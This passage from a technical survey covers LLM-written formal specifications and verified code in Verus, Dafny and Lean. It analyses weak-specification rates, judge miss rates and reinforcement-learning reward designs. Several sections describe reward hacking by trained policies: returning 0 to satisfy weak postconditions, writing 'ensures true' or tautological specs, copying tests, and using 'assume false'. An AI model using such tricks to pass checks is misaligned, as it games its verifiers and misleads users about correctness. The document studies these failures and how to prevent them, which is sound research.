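In *When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence*, Agrawal (2026) measured how well models find wrong programs that satisfy a specification known to be weak. He removed or loosened one postcondition in each of 12 Verus specifications and asked four models for a program that satisfied the weakened version but violated the task. Unlike AlphaVerus's exploit model, these models were told what the program was supposed to do. An attempt counted as a success only if the program verified against the weakened specification, failed against the original, and gave a wrong answer on a test case.

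With three independent attempts, the models succeeded in 85 of 144 trials (59.0%). The first attempt succeeded in 26.4% of trials. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, at 69.4%, and Qwen3-Coder did worst, at 50.0%. These rates are low considering that seven of the 12 weakened specifications placed no condition on the output, so any program would have satisfied them. They are low partly because some answers were not valid code.

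More attempts would help, but less than the calculation for independent attempts suggests. Agrawal ran the whole experiment twice, and 48 of the 144 combinations of task, model and repeat failed both times. If every combination had the same 59% chance of success, only about 24 would have failed twice. Some models therefore seem to fail on some specifications however many attempts they get.

When Agrawal told the models how each attempt had fared with the compiler, the verifier and the tests, the success rate over three attempts fell from 59.0% to 27.1%. A model told that its program failed a test tends to correct it, but the search needs a wrong program. When he kept the same format but replaced the results with "not evaluated", the rate was 49.3%, so most of the drop came from the content of the feedback. The effect did not appear in his tests with Dafny and Lean, but for Verus, AlphaVerus's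 independent attempts look like the better design.

AlphaVerus discards a specification once it finds an exploit, but the exploit also shows what the specification is missing. Agrawal had a model repair the weakened specifications using the wrong programs it had found, then asked Claude Sonnet 5 to implement the results. With the weakened specifications, 42 of 48 implementations verified, but only 14 also satisfied the original specification. With the repaired specifications, 39 of 48 succeeded, and with the originals, 44 did.

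The wrong answers from successful exploits can also serve as tests for later specifications. In *VeriScale*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.3-Codex attack Lean specifications written by older models. They ran the attack programs on valid inputs and kept each wrong answer that a specification accepted. Adding these to the VERINA benchmark, along with many more ordinary test cases, reduced GPT-5.5's score for writing specifications from 68.8% to 44.4%. The new tests cost about $59 in model calls. Bai and colleagues added several kinds of test at once, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the attacks. But the drop does show that specifications that passed the old tests were often faulty.

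### How bad examples spread

To test the screens, Aggarwal and colleagues ran the pipeline without them on 100 of the Dafny programs. The number of translations that verified rose quickly, but mainly because of `assume(false)`. At first only one translation contained it, but that translation entered the pool and appeared in later prompts, and soon the model was adding `assume(false)` to every program. The number of correct translations stopped growing.

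Blocking that statement didn't solve the problem. Some of the new translations had specifications that were trivial, or reasonable except for small gaps. Others used a rare debugging option that permits infinite loops. A postcondition applies only when a function returns, so a function that loops forever satisfies any postcondition.

None of this required any training. According to the appendix, each prompt contains a random half of the available examples, so a single bad translation would appear in about half of all later prompts. The verifier also favors bad translations, because weak specifications are easier to prove. Suppose 5% of translations have a trivial specification and all of these verify, while the other 95% are faithful and only 5% of those verify. Trivial specifications would then make up 51% of the translations that reach the screens.

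The ablation shows that a pipeline like this needs screening, but not which screens it needs, because Aggarwal and colleagues removed all three at once. They also don't report how many translations each screen rejected. The exploit check found 579 exploits, although several could be attacks on the same specification. The paper doesn't report an audit of the 247 translations that passed screening, so the number of weak specifications among them is unknown.

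Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EXVERUS*, found faulty specifications that the screens had missed. They inspected the collection's translated tasks before using them as a benchmark, and many had preconditions or postconditions that were always true. They had a language model judge each program five times with slightly different prompts and kept those that most of the verdicts accepted, which left 67 tasks. We can't calculate an error rate from this because they don't say how many tasks they started with, and their judge may have rejected some good ones.

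### Why a good filter fails at high volume

Even an accurate set of screens will let weak specifications through if it sees enough of them. Suppose the screens together accept 1% of weak specifications. If 32 weak translations of the same Dafny program reach them, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one enters the pool is

$$1 - 0.99^{32} \approx 27.5\%.$$

AlphaVerus samples 256 translations per program in each round. If all of them were weak and verified, the chance would be 92%. The chance also grows over repeated rounds, reaching 80% after five rounds with 32 weak translations each.

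At these rates, if 100 source programs each produce 32 weak translations, we would expect 27 or 28 of the programs to put at least one weak specification in the pool. To keep that chance below 5% for a single program, the screens could accept no more than 0.16% of weak specifications. Clover's result of zero acceptances out of 60 is compatible with a rate about thirty times as high.

The errors probably aren't independent. Translations of the same program often share a weakness, and a screen that misses it once is likely to miss it again. In the extreme case, the screens would accept either all 32 translations or none. The chance of any getting through would then be only 1%, but if it happened, all 32 would enter the pool together. The expected number of weak translations accepted is 0.32 whether or not the errors are independent.

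A builder can give a bad specification fewer chances to pass by grouping translations that have the same specification and screening each specification once. This should help a lot in a pipeline like AlphaVerus, because the model is prompted to keep the specification and change only the code and proof. The builder should also record rejected specifications, so that an identical one can't pass by luck in a later round.

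### When a model invents the specifications

AlphaVerus can only translate programs that people have already written. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) removes that limit by having a language model, the *proposer*, invent new specifications. A second model, the *solver*, writes programs and proofs for them. Wilf and colleagues start with 274 problems from AlphaVerus's translations and use a small model with 3 billion parameters. AlphaVerus leaves its model's weights unchanged, but Wilf and colleagues train the solver after each round on the solutions that Verus accepted, which is a simple form of reinforcement learning.

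The solver makes ten attempts at each problem, and its success rate determines the difficulty label. A problem is easy if at least 80% of the attempts verify, medium from 20% to 80%, hard below 20%, and impossible if none do. The proposer is given three examples from each group and asked for new problems at all four levels in equal numbers.

Before the solver tries a new specification, Verus checks that it is well formed. The system attaches the specification to a dummy function that contains `assume(false)` and turns off verification of the body. AlphaVerus bans `assume(false)` because it makes the code irrelevant, but that is useful here because the test checks only the specification. On average, 47.7% of the distinct proposals passed. Skipping this step didn't change the results, because malformed problems can't be solved, but it more than doubled the computation used for attempted solutions.

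The system does not screen for trivial specifications. A specification such as `result == result` is well formed, and the solver will nearly always succeed on it, so it is labeled "easy" and its solution joins the training data. The system limits the damage indirectly by removing duplicate specifications, training on at most one solution to each problem, and asking for harder problems as well as easy ones. But the requested difficulty only loosely matches the solver's success rate, which averaged 55% on problems meant to be easy and 36% on those meant to be hard, with a wide spread in both groups.

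Weak specifications do less harm here than in AlphaVerus because they don't have to match a user's requirement. The proposer's specification defines the whole problem, so a trivial specification is an easy exercise. Its solution is correct, but the solver learns little from it. Weak specifications would again be dangerous if someone used the proposer's output as examples of how to specify real tasks.

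Wilf and colleagues tested three parts of the system by removing them one at a time. The full system averaged 43.3% across three benchmarks and three numbers of attempts. The average fell to 40.9% without the difficulty labels, to 38.7% with a fixed set of examples for the proposer, and to 27.9% when the solver was trained on all its solutions, including those that Verus had rejected. They didn't test adding a screen for trivial specifications, and no published ablation of a later pipeline seems to isolate the effect of a single specification critic.

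One of the three benchmarks is the set of AlphaVerus translations, where the solver solved 65.6% of the tasks in a single attempt. Some of those successes may be due to the always-true conditions that Yang and colleagues found in AlphaVerus's output. The other two benchmarks use problems from independent sources, so they are better evidence that the training worked. On those two, the solver trained on both the original and the invented problems solved 25.3% and 16.2% of the tasks in a single attempt, while a solver trained only on the original problems solved 11.0% on each.

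## Estimating how many weak specifications get through

Without an audit of AlphaVerus's pool, nobody can say how many of its specifications are weak. For any check, a builder can estimate the share of weak specifications among those it accepts from three numbers. The *starting rate*, w, is the share of specifications that are weak before the check runs. The *miss rate*, m, is the share of weak specifications that the check accepts. The *false-rejection rate*, f, is the share of faithful specifications that it rejects. If every specification is either weak or faithful, then

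$$\text{share of accepted specifications that are weak} = \frac{wm}{wm + (1-w)(1-f)}.$$

The check multiplies the ratio of weak to faithful specifications by m/(1 − f). This factor describes the check, while the starting ratio depends on the tasks and on who wrote the specifications.

### How common weak specifications are to begin with

The best-known starting rate comes from the inspection of the vericoding benchmark described earlier. Bursuc and colleagues read successful solutions for signs that a model had cheated, and found roughly 9% of specifications too weak and another 15% poorly translated. They don't say how many solutions they read, but five from each of eight or nine sources in each of Dafny, Verus and Lean would make about 120. If 11 of 120 specifications were too weak, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 5% to 16%.

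The estimated rate also depends on which solutions were sampled. Weak specifications are easier to satisfy, so they are probably more common among solved tasks than in the benchmark as a whole, especially in Lean, where models solved only 27% of the tasks. Each source contributed five solutions regardless of its size, so in Verus a source with 58 tasks counted as much as one with 581.

Many of the weak Verus specifications came from translation errors, while some in Lean were already weak in the original source. People had written many of the originals, so 9% is a poor estimate of how often a model writes a weak specification from a user's requirement.

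That rate can be much higher. *SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave models 178 theorems at postgraduate or research level to state and prove in Lean. Lean accepted the output of the best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and a Lean search tool, for 61.8% of the theorems. Only 11.2% of the system's outputs matched the intended theorem, so about 82% of the accepted outputs were unfaithful.

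### Running specifications on adversarial tests

Verus-SpecGym labels specifications by running them instead of having an expert read each one. Agarwal and colleagues took its 581 tasks from Codeforces, a programming competition site. For each task, an agent receives a problem statement and writes a precondition and a postcondition in Verus.

Verus specifications are logical formulas, so a computer can't normally run them. Agarwal and colleagues extended a Verus feature called `exec_spec`, which compiles a specification into ordinary Rust code. A `forall` over a limited range, for example, becomes a loop. The evaluator first tries to prove with Verus that the specification accepts or rejects each test. If both proofs fail, it runs the compiled version.

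There are four groups of tests, and a specification must give the right verdict on every test to pass.

| Group | Average number per task | Right verdict | Fault if the verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid inputs | 80 | accept | too weak |
| Invalid inputs | 21 | reject | too strong |
| Correct outputs | 78 | accept | too strong |
| Wrong outputs | 55 | reject | too weak |

The official Codeforces tests supply only valid inputs and correct outputs. Most of the invalid inputs and wrong outputs come from *hacks*, inputs that competitors write to break each other's solutions after those solutions have passed the official tests. A precondition should reject any hack that Codeforces rejects as invalid. When a valid hack makes the attacked program give a wrong answer, a postcondition should reject that answer.

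One task is to arrange the integers from l to r in pairs whose members have no common divisor above 1. GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model from OpenAI, wrote a postcondition that only ruled out pairs of even numbers. For the integers 3 to 6, the postcondition accepted the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 6), although 3 divides both numbers in the second pair. Two hacks had made competitors' programs give this answer, so the tests caught the mistake.

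The next table shows the share of tasks solved when the evaluator used only the tests a specification should accept and when it used all four groups.

| Model | Tests to accept only | All four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |

Of the GPT-5.3 Codex specifications that accepted everything they should, about a quarter also accepted something they shouldn't. A test set without hacks would have missed most of those. The three open-weight models solved 21.5% to 25.5% of the tasks, and many of their specifications didn't compile. Newer models would probably do better.

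These errors often occurred on problems that the model could solve. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3 Codex write Python programs for 187 problems where its specification had failed and each input had only one correct output. It solved 153.

### A judge that missed a quarter of the faults

Agarwal and colleagues then tested whether a language model could find the same faults by reading. GPT-5.3 Codex judged its own specifications for the 527 tasks where they had compiled. The prompt contained the problem statement, the specification, and a few of the original tests with their Verus versions. The model acted as a direct judge, answering "correct" or "incorrect".

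The tests had found faults in 191 of the 527 specifications, or 36%. The judge accepted 49 of those 191, a miss rate of 25.7%, with a 95% interval of about 20% to 32%. It also rejected 26 of the 336 specifications that had passed every test, a false-rejection rate of 7.7%. Of the 359 specifications it accepted, 49 (13.6%) were faulty.

The 25.7% includes both specifications that were too strong and ones that were too weak, and Agarwal and colleagues don't give separate rates. Some of the 336 specifications that passed may have faults that no test exposed. In that case, some of the 26 rejections were right, and the true share of faulty specifications among those accepted was above 13.6%.

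### Working out what remains

Suppose a model writes 1,000 specifications, of which 100 are weak and 900 are faithful. The table first uses the Dafny rates from *claimcheck* (94.5% of unfaithful specifications rejected, 91.7% of faithful ones accepted). It then replaces the 5.5% miss rate with the Verus judge's 26% and leaves the acceptance rate unchanged.

| | Miss rate 5.5% | Miss rate 26% |
|---|---|---|
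| Weak specifications accepted | 5.5 | 26 |
| Faithful specifications accepted | 825 | 825 |
| Faithful specifications lost | 75 | 75 |
| Share of accepted specifications that are weak | 0.7% | 3% |

Even the better check therefore rejects 75 faithful specifications to remove about 95 weak ones. Using the Verus judge's own false-rejection rate would reduce the 75 to about 70 and leave the 3% unchanged.

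The 0.7% estimate is uncertain. Claimcheck missed 10 of 182 unfaithful specifications, which is compatible with a true miss rate between about 3% and 10%. If the starting rate could also be between 5% and 16%, the estimate could range from 0.2% to 2%. The true range is wider still, because the 182 specifications are variants of only 62 programs.

The calculation assumes that a check makes errors at the same rate on new specifications as on the benchmark, and that the benchmark's labels are right. It also treats every specification as either weak or faithful, which leaves out those that are too strong but not weak.

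The result depends as much on the starting rate as on the check. The next table keeps the check's error rates and replaces the 10% starting rate with others from this section. Unlike the 10%, these rates include faults other than weakness, so the last two columns give the share of accepted specifications that are unfaithful in any way.

| Starting rate | Based on | Miss rate 5.5% | Miss rate 26% |
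|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | a round figure for weak specifications in vericoding | 0.7% | 3% |
| 24% | vericoding, with poor translations included | 1.9% | 8% |
| 36% | GPT-5.3 Codex on Verus-SpecGym | 3.3% | 14% |
| 82% | Lean outputs in *SHADOWBENCH* | 21% | 56% |

The last row is an illustration, because neither check's error rates on research-level mathematics are known. But it shows that even when a check scores well on a benchmark, a fifth of the specifications it accepts can be unfaithful if the task is hard for the model writing them.

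Retrying after a rejection can undo much of the check's benefit. Suppose a model misreads 10% of tasks and writes a weak specification for them on every attempt, but always writes a faithful one for the rest. If the builder abandons a task after one rejection, 0.7% of the accepted specifications will be weak. If the builder keeps asking for new specifications until the check accepts one, every task eventually gets a specification, and 10% of them will be weak, the same share as without the check.

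Real errors lie between this extreme and complete independence. GPT-5.3 Codex attempted all the Verus-SpecGym tasks three times and failed all three attempts on 142 of them. If failures were independent and equally likely on every task, it would have failed all three on about 47. A builder who allows retries should therefore limit them and measure the share of weak specifications after the last one.

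### Planted, natural and selected errors

A miss rate is an average over different kinds of error, so it changes when the mix of errors changes. Suppose a judge misses 2% of specifications that contradict the requirement and 30% of those that only leave something out. On a test set where 90% of the errors are contradictions and 10% are omissions, its miss rate is 4.8%. If the errors in actual use are 30% contradictions and 70% omissions, its miss rate is 21.6%.

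Planted errors are convenient because whoever plants them knows the right label. They tend to be single, clean changes, such as a shifted index or a deleted condition. Errors that models make on their own can be messier. In an example from *VeriAct* (Misu, Ma and Lopes, 2026), the verifier accepted a model-written specification for a Java method that switches the case of letters and returns other characters unchanged. The postcondition requires only that a lowercase letter become *some* uppercase letter, so a program that turned "b" into "Q" would satisfy it. It places no condition on the result for uppercase letters, and the precondition excludes digits.

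Natural errors aren't always harder to catch, because several faults in one specification give a judge more to notice. But some natural errors look very close to the right answer, like the rule against pairs of even numbers. In the *Mathesis* test described earlier, a direct judge accepted about 20 of the 43 unfaithful statements that a model had written.

How errors are planted can also change the result. *FaithformBench* (2026) measures how often models silently correct a mistake when they translate mathematics into a formal language. Its main experiments use mistakes written by a language model. When fixed text rules produced the mistakes instead, 9 to 11 percentage points of one model's results moved to a different category on the three harder datasets, probably because these mistakes were easier to spot. The other models' results changed little.

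Asking a model to plant more realistic errors may not be enough, because errors that each look realistic can still occur in the wrong proportions. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), human annotators mistook 83.7% of the model-written faulty programs for students' work. But about two thirds of the model's bugs were in a condition or at a boundary, while 28.3% of the real students' programs fell into an "other" category.

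The overall detection rate for planted faults can be a poor guide to the errors a grader lets through if real faults occur in different proportions. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted faults in the records of AI agents doing clinical tasks. The benchmark's own grader detected 91% of the faults overall but none of the 38 in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check. Among 587 unedited runs that this grader had accepted, a separate rule-based checker found nine faults, all of them missing laboratory checks.

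Training against a check also changes the mixture, because it favours whatever passes, so a miss rate measured beforehand can be far too low.

The gap between claimcheck's 5.5% and the Verus judge's 26% can't be attributed to the difference between planted and natural errors alone, because the two checks also used different models, prompts and languages, and competition problems are harder to specify than textbook programs. Running claimcheck on the 527 specifications from Verus-SpecGym would be a fairer test, but nobody seems to have done this.

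### A sample that gives a useful estimate

The best sample is drawn at random, before the check runs, from specifications produced by the system the builder intends to use, on the tasks it will face. It should include many tasks, because repeated attempts at one task often share a mistake. Whoever labels the specifications shouldn't see the check's results.

The number of *faulty* specifications limits how precisely the miss rate can be measured. Clover's trial on MBPP-DFY-50 used natural errors but had only six faulty programs. To measure a miss rate near 26% to within five percentage points, a builder needs about 300 weak specifications. If 10% of specifications are weak before checking, the builder must label about 3,000 to find that many.

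Labeling the accepted and rejected specifications at different rates takes less work. With claimcheck's error rates, the check would accept about 831 of the 1,000 specifications above and reject 169. The builder could label all 169 rejections and a random 300 of the acceptances. From the rejections, the builder would learn how many faithful specifications the check wrongly rejects. The 300 acceptances would probably include about two weak specifications, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.1% to 2.4% for the share of accepted specifications that are weak. The miss rate would remain uncertain, anywhere from about 1% to 17%, but someone deciding whether to use the accepted specifications mainly needs to know what share of them are weak.

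If none of the 300 were weak, the builder could conclude that the share was probably below 1%.

Tests can do much of the labelling when the right answers are known. Agarwal and colleagues calculated how their scores would have changed with fewer tests. The scores fell sharply over the first few tests and levelled off after about 25 to 50 per group, although some models' scores took 50 to 75 tests of correct outputs to level off. The calculation covers only faults that the full set of tests exposed, so it can't show how many faults the tests all missed.

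Few builders have a supply of hacks, but a language model can write tests to use instead. In *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a model splits the requirement into small statements and writes tests for each one, including invalid inputs and wrong outputs. If the task is to find the most frequent element of a list, for example, the list [1, 2] tests the rule for ties. A reference program supplies the correct outputs. If a model also wrote that program, its mistakes can end up in the labels, so a person should check a sample of the labels.

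For specifications that can't be run, Han and colleagues have experts approve a set of simpler statements that together are equivalent to the intended theorem. Lean then tests whether a new statement implies each of them and follows from all of them together. This test agreed with expert judgement on 98.8% of outputs. Preparing the simpler statements took about ten minutes per problem, but it requires already having a correct formal version of the theorem.

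Once a builder knows a check's error rates, its acceptance rate on a new batch gives an estimate of the starting rate without further labelling. If A is the share of specifications that the check accepts, then

$$w = \frac{1 - f - A}{1 - f - m}.$$

This rearranges the correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). With claimcheck's error rates, an acceptance rate of 83.1% implies that 10% of the batch is weak. If the true false-rejection rate were 5% instead of 8.3%, the same acceptance rate would imply 13%, so small errors in f have a large effect on the estimate.

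The error rates may also change when a different model writes the specifications. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against using one set of error rates for several models without evidence that they apply to each. A builder who changes the model should therefore label a new sample. Anyone publishing a check should report the number of labelled examples and an interval for each error rate.

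## Training a model with the checks as its reward

When a check supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, a policy that writes only code and a proof can exploit weaknesses already in the specification it is given. A policy that also writes the specification can introduce new weaknesses.

### Rewards within a group

Most of the projects below use *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) or a close variant. For each task, the policy writes a group of attempts, typically between 4 and 16. An attempt with reward $r_i$ gets the *advantage*

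$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover the attempts in the group. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. An attempt with a low reward can therefore gain ground if the rest of its group did worse.

If every attempt in a group gets the same reward, the group teaches the policy nothing. With a pass-or-fail reward, a success probability p and K independent attempts, the chance of a useful mixture is

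$$1 - p^K - (1-p)^K.$$

A group of eight attempts has a 99% chance of including both successes and failures when the policy succeeds half the time, but only a 15% chance when it succeeds 2% of the time. Shortcuts influence training most on tasks that the policy can't yet solve, because an attempt that takes a shortcut may be the only one in its group to earn a reward.

### Writing code for a given specification

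In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Dafny code for specifications it was not allowed to change. The 618 training tasks and 265 held-out tasks came from the vericoding benchmark of Bursuc and colleagues and were based on APPS, a collection of programming problems. The reward was 1 for a program that verified and 0.1 for one that compiled but did not verify. It was 0 if the program altered a precondition or postcondition, or bypassed the proof with a statement such as `assume false`.

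The average held-out reward rose from 0.022 before training to a peak of 0.581. Because of the partial credit, a reward of 0.581 means that between 53% and 58% of programs verified. By the last checkpoint, the held-out reward had fallen to 0.539, while the reward on the training tasks had reached 0.752.

Tan then read the policy's answers to the five held-out tasks that the training run logged. One specification required only that the result be at least 0, and the policy returned 0. Another required the result to equal the output of a helper function that computed the area of a farm, and the policy called the helper. The answers to all five tasks grew shorter during training and settled into repeated templates.

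Tan calls both tricks "specification hacking", but they do different kinds of harm. The program that returns 0 is wrong, and Dafny accepted it because the specification was weak. The program that calls the helper gives the right area, so it harms only the training, which was meant to teach the policy to write algorithms.

Five tasks out of 265 prove that these tricks occurred but are too few to estimate how much of the 0.581 came from them. The thesis also defines a "hack rate", the share of verified programs that changed the specification or used a forbidden construct. That rate would miss both tricks, since each program did not change its specification and verified normally.

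### Filtering out weak tasks

Tan's remedy was to remove bad tasks before training. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each Dafny task in the whole vericoding benchmark from 0 to 3 for difficulty, for faithfulness to the problem description, and for how much of the solution the specification gave away. The filter kept 1,149 of 2,334 tasks. It removed 71% of the APPS tasks but only 34% of those from DafnyBench. Some of the removed tasks were merely easy, so these percentages don't count faulty specifications. (The thesis prints the faithfulness condition twice and gives no threshold for leaked solutions.)

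On the filtered tasks, held-out reward started at 0.003, peaked at 0.247 and fell to 0.097 by the end of the run. The difference between 0.581 and 0.247 is not a reliable measure of how much of the first score came from gaming, because the filtered tasks came from eight sources instead of one, the held-out tasks were different, and the policy had to write its answer as structured fields instead of a single block of code. The filter also deliberately removed easy tasks, which would have lowered the score of even a policy that never gamed anything.

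The final reward of 0.097 is hard to interpret even on its own. The thesis abstract describes it as a verified pass rate of 9.7%, but a policy that verified nothing and compiled 97% of its programs would get the same reward. The training reward also fell over the same period, from 0.197 to 0.090, so the policy had become worse on both sets of tasks rather than overfitting the training set.

Claude acted as a direct judge here, and the thesis reports no error rates for it, so some weak specifications probably survived the filtering. Tan doesn't report how often the policy exploited weak specifications, so the amount of gaming that remained is unknown. Running the verified programs on ordinary test cases with known answers would give an estimate, and doing the same for the first policy would let readers compare the two runs.

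A later run raised the share of held-out tasks solved from 5.4% to 31.1%. It used a 30-billion-parameter model, allowed four attempts with the verifier's messages in between, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for tampering with the specification. These changes were all made at once, so the result doesn't show which helped. The verifier's messages may have mattered less than the design suggests, since 87 of the 90 successes in the held-out logs came on the first attempt.

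### Making tampering unprofitable

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also fixes the specification in advance, but uses a more informative reward. The policy is an agent with up to 20 turns. It can run the verifier, read which parts of the proof failed, execute the program and submit any number of times, and its best submission counts.

Before an episode begins, the system verifies the task's specification without any implementation and counts the conditions left to prove, which are called *proof obligations*. It sorts them into categories c, such as postconditions and array bounds. If category c has $N_c$ obligations and the submission fails $e_c$ of them, the *obligation ratio* is

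$$\Omega = \frac{\sum_c w_c \, \max(0, N_c - e_c)/N_c}{\sum_c w_c}.$$

When the task is to write code, postconditions have a weight $w_c$ of 1, and the other categories have weights of 0.5 or 0.25. Fixing the counts beforehand prevents the policy from gaining credit by adding easy obligations, such as the loop invariant `true`.

The score of a submission is

$$s = \Omega - 1 \cdot [\text{specification changed}] - 3 \cdot [\text{proof check failed}] + 2 \cdot [\text{verified}],$$

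where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The proof check looks for assumptions and other constructs that make the verifier accept an obligation without proving it. The bonus of 2 is only for programs that pass both this check and the comparison with the original specification.

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Verified, with the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Partly proved, with the original specification | 0 to 1 |
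| Specification changed | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| An obligation assumed instead of proved | −2 or lower |

Suppose a policy can't prove that the result of `MaxArray` occurs in the array. If it deleted that postcondition, everything else would verify and the obligation ratio would be 1, but the deletion would make the score 0. If the only obligations were that postcondition and one other, keeping both and proving only the other would score 0.5. The policy would therefore get more reward for the partial proof than for tampering.

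The paper's equation and text give different conditions for the bonus, which matters to anyone copying this reward. The equation includes only the proof check, so a verified program with a changed specification would get the bonus and could score up to 2, beating every partial proof. According to the text, a program with a changed specification gets no bonus, and the ordering depends on that rule.

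Training with this reward raised the share of held-out DafnyBench tasks that a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model verified from 66.1% to 93.5%. On SWE-Proof, whose specifications describe fixes to real Python projects, the share rose from 56.3% to 100%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Ma and colleagues chose each checkpoint for its best held-out score. But they chose the comparison checkpoints the same way, and the model trained with a pass-or-fail reward in the same setup reached only 71.0% on DafnyBench.

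These checks don't test whether the specification is faithful, and because the specification is frozen, any faults in it remain. If it requires only that the result be at least 0, a program that always returns 0 satisfies every obligation, leaves the specification intact and earns the maximum score of 3.

In one experiment, the policy had to fix a bug in a real repository and verify a separate Python model of the required behaviour. The project's own hidden tests graded the fix, providing an outside test of the result. The best held-out rates were 88.1% for verification and 72.5% for fixing the bug. Some of the gap may come from weak specifications and some from patches that don't match the verified model, but the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes. The bug-fix rate rose from 59.6%, but verification alone did not produce that improvement, because the hidden tests were also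 part of the reward.

### Paying for a stronger specification

When a model writes its own specification, rewarding it only for passing verification encourages it to write a weak one. An obvious choice is `ensures true`, which verifies against any program that terminates without errors.

The policy in *Re:Form* receives a Dafny program without annotations and has to add the specification and any other annotations the proof needs. When the reward came from the verifier alone, the policy exploited it by writing weak specifications, so *Re:Form* also rewards logical strength. The policy earns this extra reward, with no partial credit, only if Dafny proves that the new specification implies a reference specification, which means that it is at least as strong.

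Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the reference specifications in the training data, so they may be weak, and the reward gives a policy no incentive to go beyond matching them. *SpecRL* gives an example from a policy trained with this kind of reward. A method searches a list and returns whether it found a given name. The reference specification said that if the answer is "yes", the name is in the list, but it allowed "no" in every case. The policy added that the answer must be "yes" if the *first* item matches. This made the specification stronger than the reference and earned the full reward, although it still allowed the method to answer "no" when the name came later in the list.

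*SpecRL* replaces the reference with wrong answers. To prepare the tests, a language model proposes inputs for each program, the system runs the program to get the real outputs, and the model then suggests plausible wrong ones. Of the eight wrong answers for the list search, the reference rejected two, the specification that mentioned the first item rejected five, and the one that *SpecRL*'s policy wrote rejected all eight. Preparing more than 58,000 such tests for about 5,000 programs cost around $250 in model calls.

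A specification earns 0.05 if the system can extract it from the model's output, another 0.15 if it compiles, and 0.30 more if the program verifies. If it passes all three checks, it can earn up to 0.50 more, in proportion to the wrong answers it rejects. For an array-maximum method with four wrong answers, a specification that requires the result to be at least every element rejects one of them and scores 0.625. Also requiring the result to occur in the array raises the score to 0.875. To earn the last 0.125, the specification must include a rule for empty arrays, for which this program returns −1.

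Under this scheme, `ensures true` would score 0.50 even though it rejects nothing. A non-trivial specification that compiled but failed to verify would score 0.20, so a policy that rarely completes a proof would learn to write the trivial specification instead. *SpecRL* therefore gives zero to vacuous clauses such as `ensures true` and `requires false`. A rule that matches only particular wordings would miss other vacuous clauses, such as `m == m`, which would still score 0.50.

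After reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter policy's specifications rejected 24.3% of the wrong answers in a single attempt on DafnyComp, a set of longer programs that it hadn't trained on. They had rejected 18.2% before reinforcement learning, and specifications from a policy trained with a *Re:Form*-style reward rejected 17.6%. Reinforcement learning also nearly doubled the share of attempts that verified, but only to 10.4%. The results support using a graded reward rather than a pass-or-fail comparison with a reference, but most of the specifications were still unusable.

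Because the expected outputs come from the program itself, a specification that exactly describes a bug receives the full reward. A builder who has a requirement can avoid this by taking the expected outputs from a trusted solution, as *AuXSpec* does.

### Tests and judges together

In *AuXSpec*, the policy reads a programming problem with nine test cases and writes a specification in Lean. Three tests are valid inputs with correct outputs, three are invalid inputs, and three are valid inputs with wrong outputs. The policy writes the postcondition twice, once as a logical statement and once in a form that Lean can execute on the tests.

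Each attempt goes through a series of stages, and the first one it fails determines its reward. The last two stages use language models as judges. The first judge checks for "tautological" specifications, meaning here those whose postconditions contain an algorithm for computing the answer. Such specifications aren't necessarily weak, but proving a program against one may show only that two copies of the same algorithm agree. The second judge assesses overall quality, including whether the specification captures the problem's requirements.

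The table shows the outcomes of attempts throughout training, for policies with 27 billion and 9 billion parameters. The attempts include both new specifications and repairs of earlier ones.

| Outcome | Reward | 27B | 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed output | 0 | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Test cases copied in or treated as special cases | 0 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Repair returned unchanged | 0 | 0.4% | 0.7% |
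| Too few tests that exercise the specification | 0.1 | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Does not compile | 0.1 | 29.2% | 38.7% |
| Given test cases altered | 0.1 | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Fails a test | 0.2 | 17.0% | 18.1% |
| Tautological | 0.1 | 7.7% | 8.5% |
| Rejected for quality | 0.4 | 17.2% | 11.0% |
| Accepted, but lists candidate answers instead of stating a condition | 0.4 | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| Passes everything | 1 | 24.7% | 18.0% |

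The rules against copying or altering the tests caught only about 1% of attempts. They may still have been necessary, because the policy was penalized for these tricks throughout training and might have used them more often if they had earned reward.

The judges caught far more, rejecting 48% of the larger policy's attempts and 49% of the smaller one's among those that had passed every mechanical stage. When Kimi K3, a much larger model, wrote specifications for the project's dataset, each specification judge rejected less than 4% of those that compiled and passed their tests. The models also worked on different problems, so training pressure isn't the only possible explanation. Still, an estimate based on Kimi's output would have been far too low for how often the judges rejected the policies' attempts.

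### What happens without the judges or the tests

To see what each part contributed, the *AuXSpec* team retrained the 9-billion-parameter policy with parts of the reward removed.

Without the judges, the policy learned to restate the given test cases as the specification. Tautological specifications rose from 1.9% of its held-out attempts at step 50 to 58.8% at step 150. By then the reward accepted 84.7% of its training attempts, but only 20.0% of its held-out attempts met all the criteria, down from 35.8% at step 100.

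The full criteria include the same kind of judges as the reward, so passing them is weak evidence on its own that the judges improved the specifications. The team also used VERINA, which compares specifications with human-written references. At step 150, the policy trained without judges passed 88.4% of the time when the prompt included test cases and 52.0% when it didn't. The specifications from the policy trained with the full reward depended much less on having tests to copy, passing 71.7% of the time with them and 67.3% without them at step 140.

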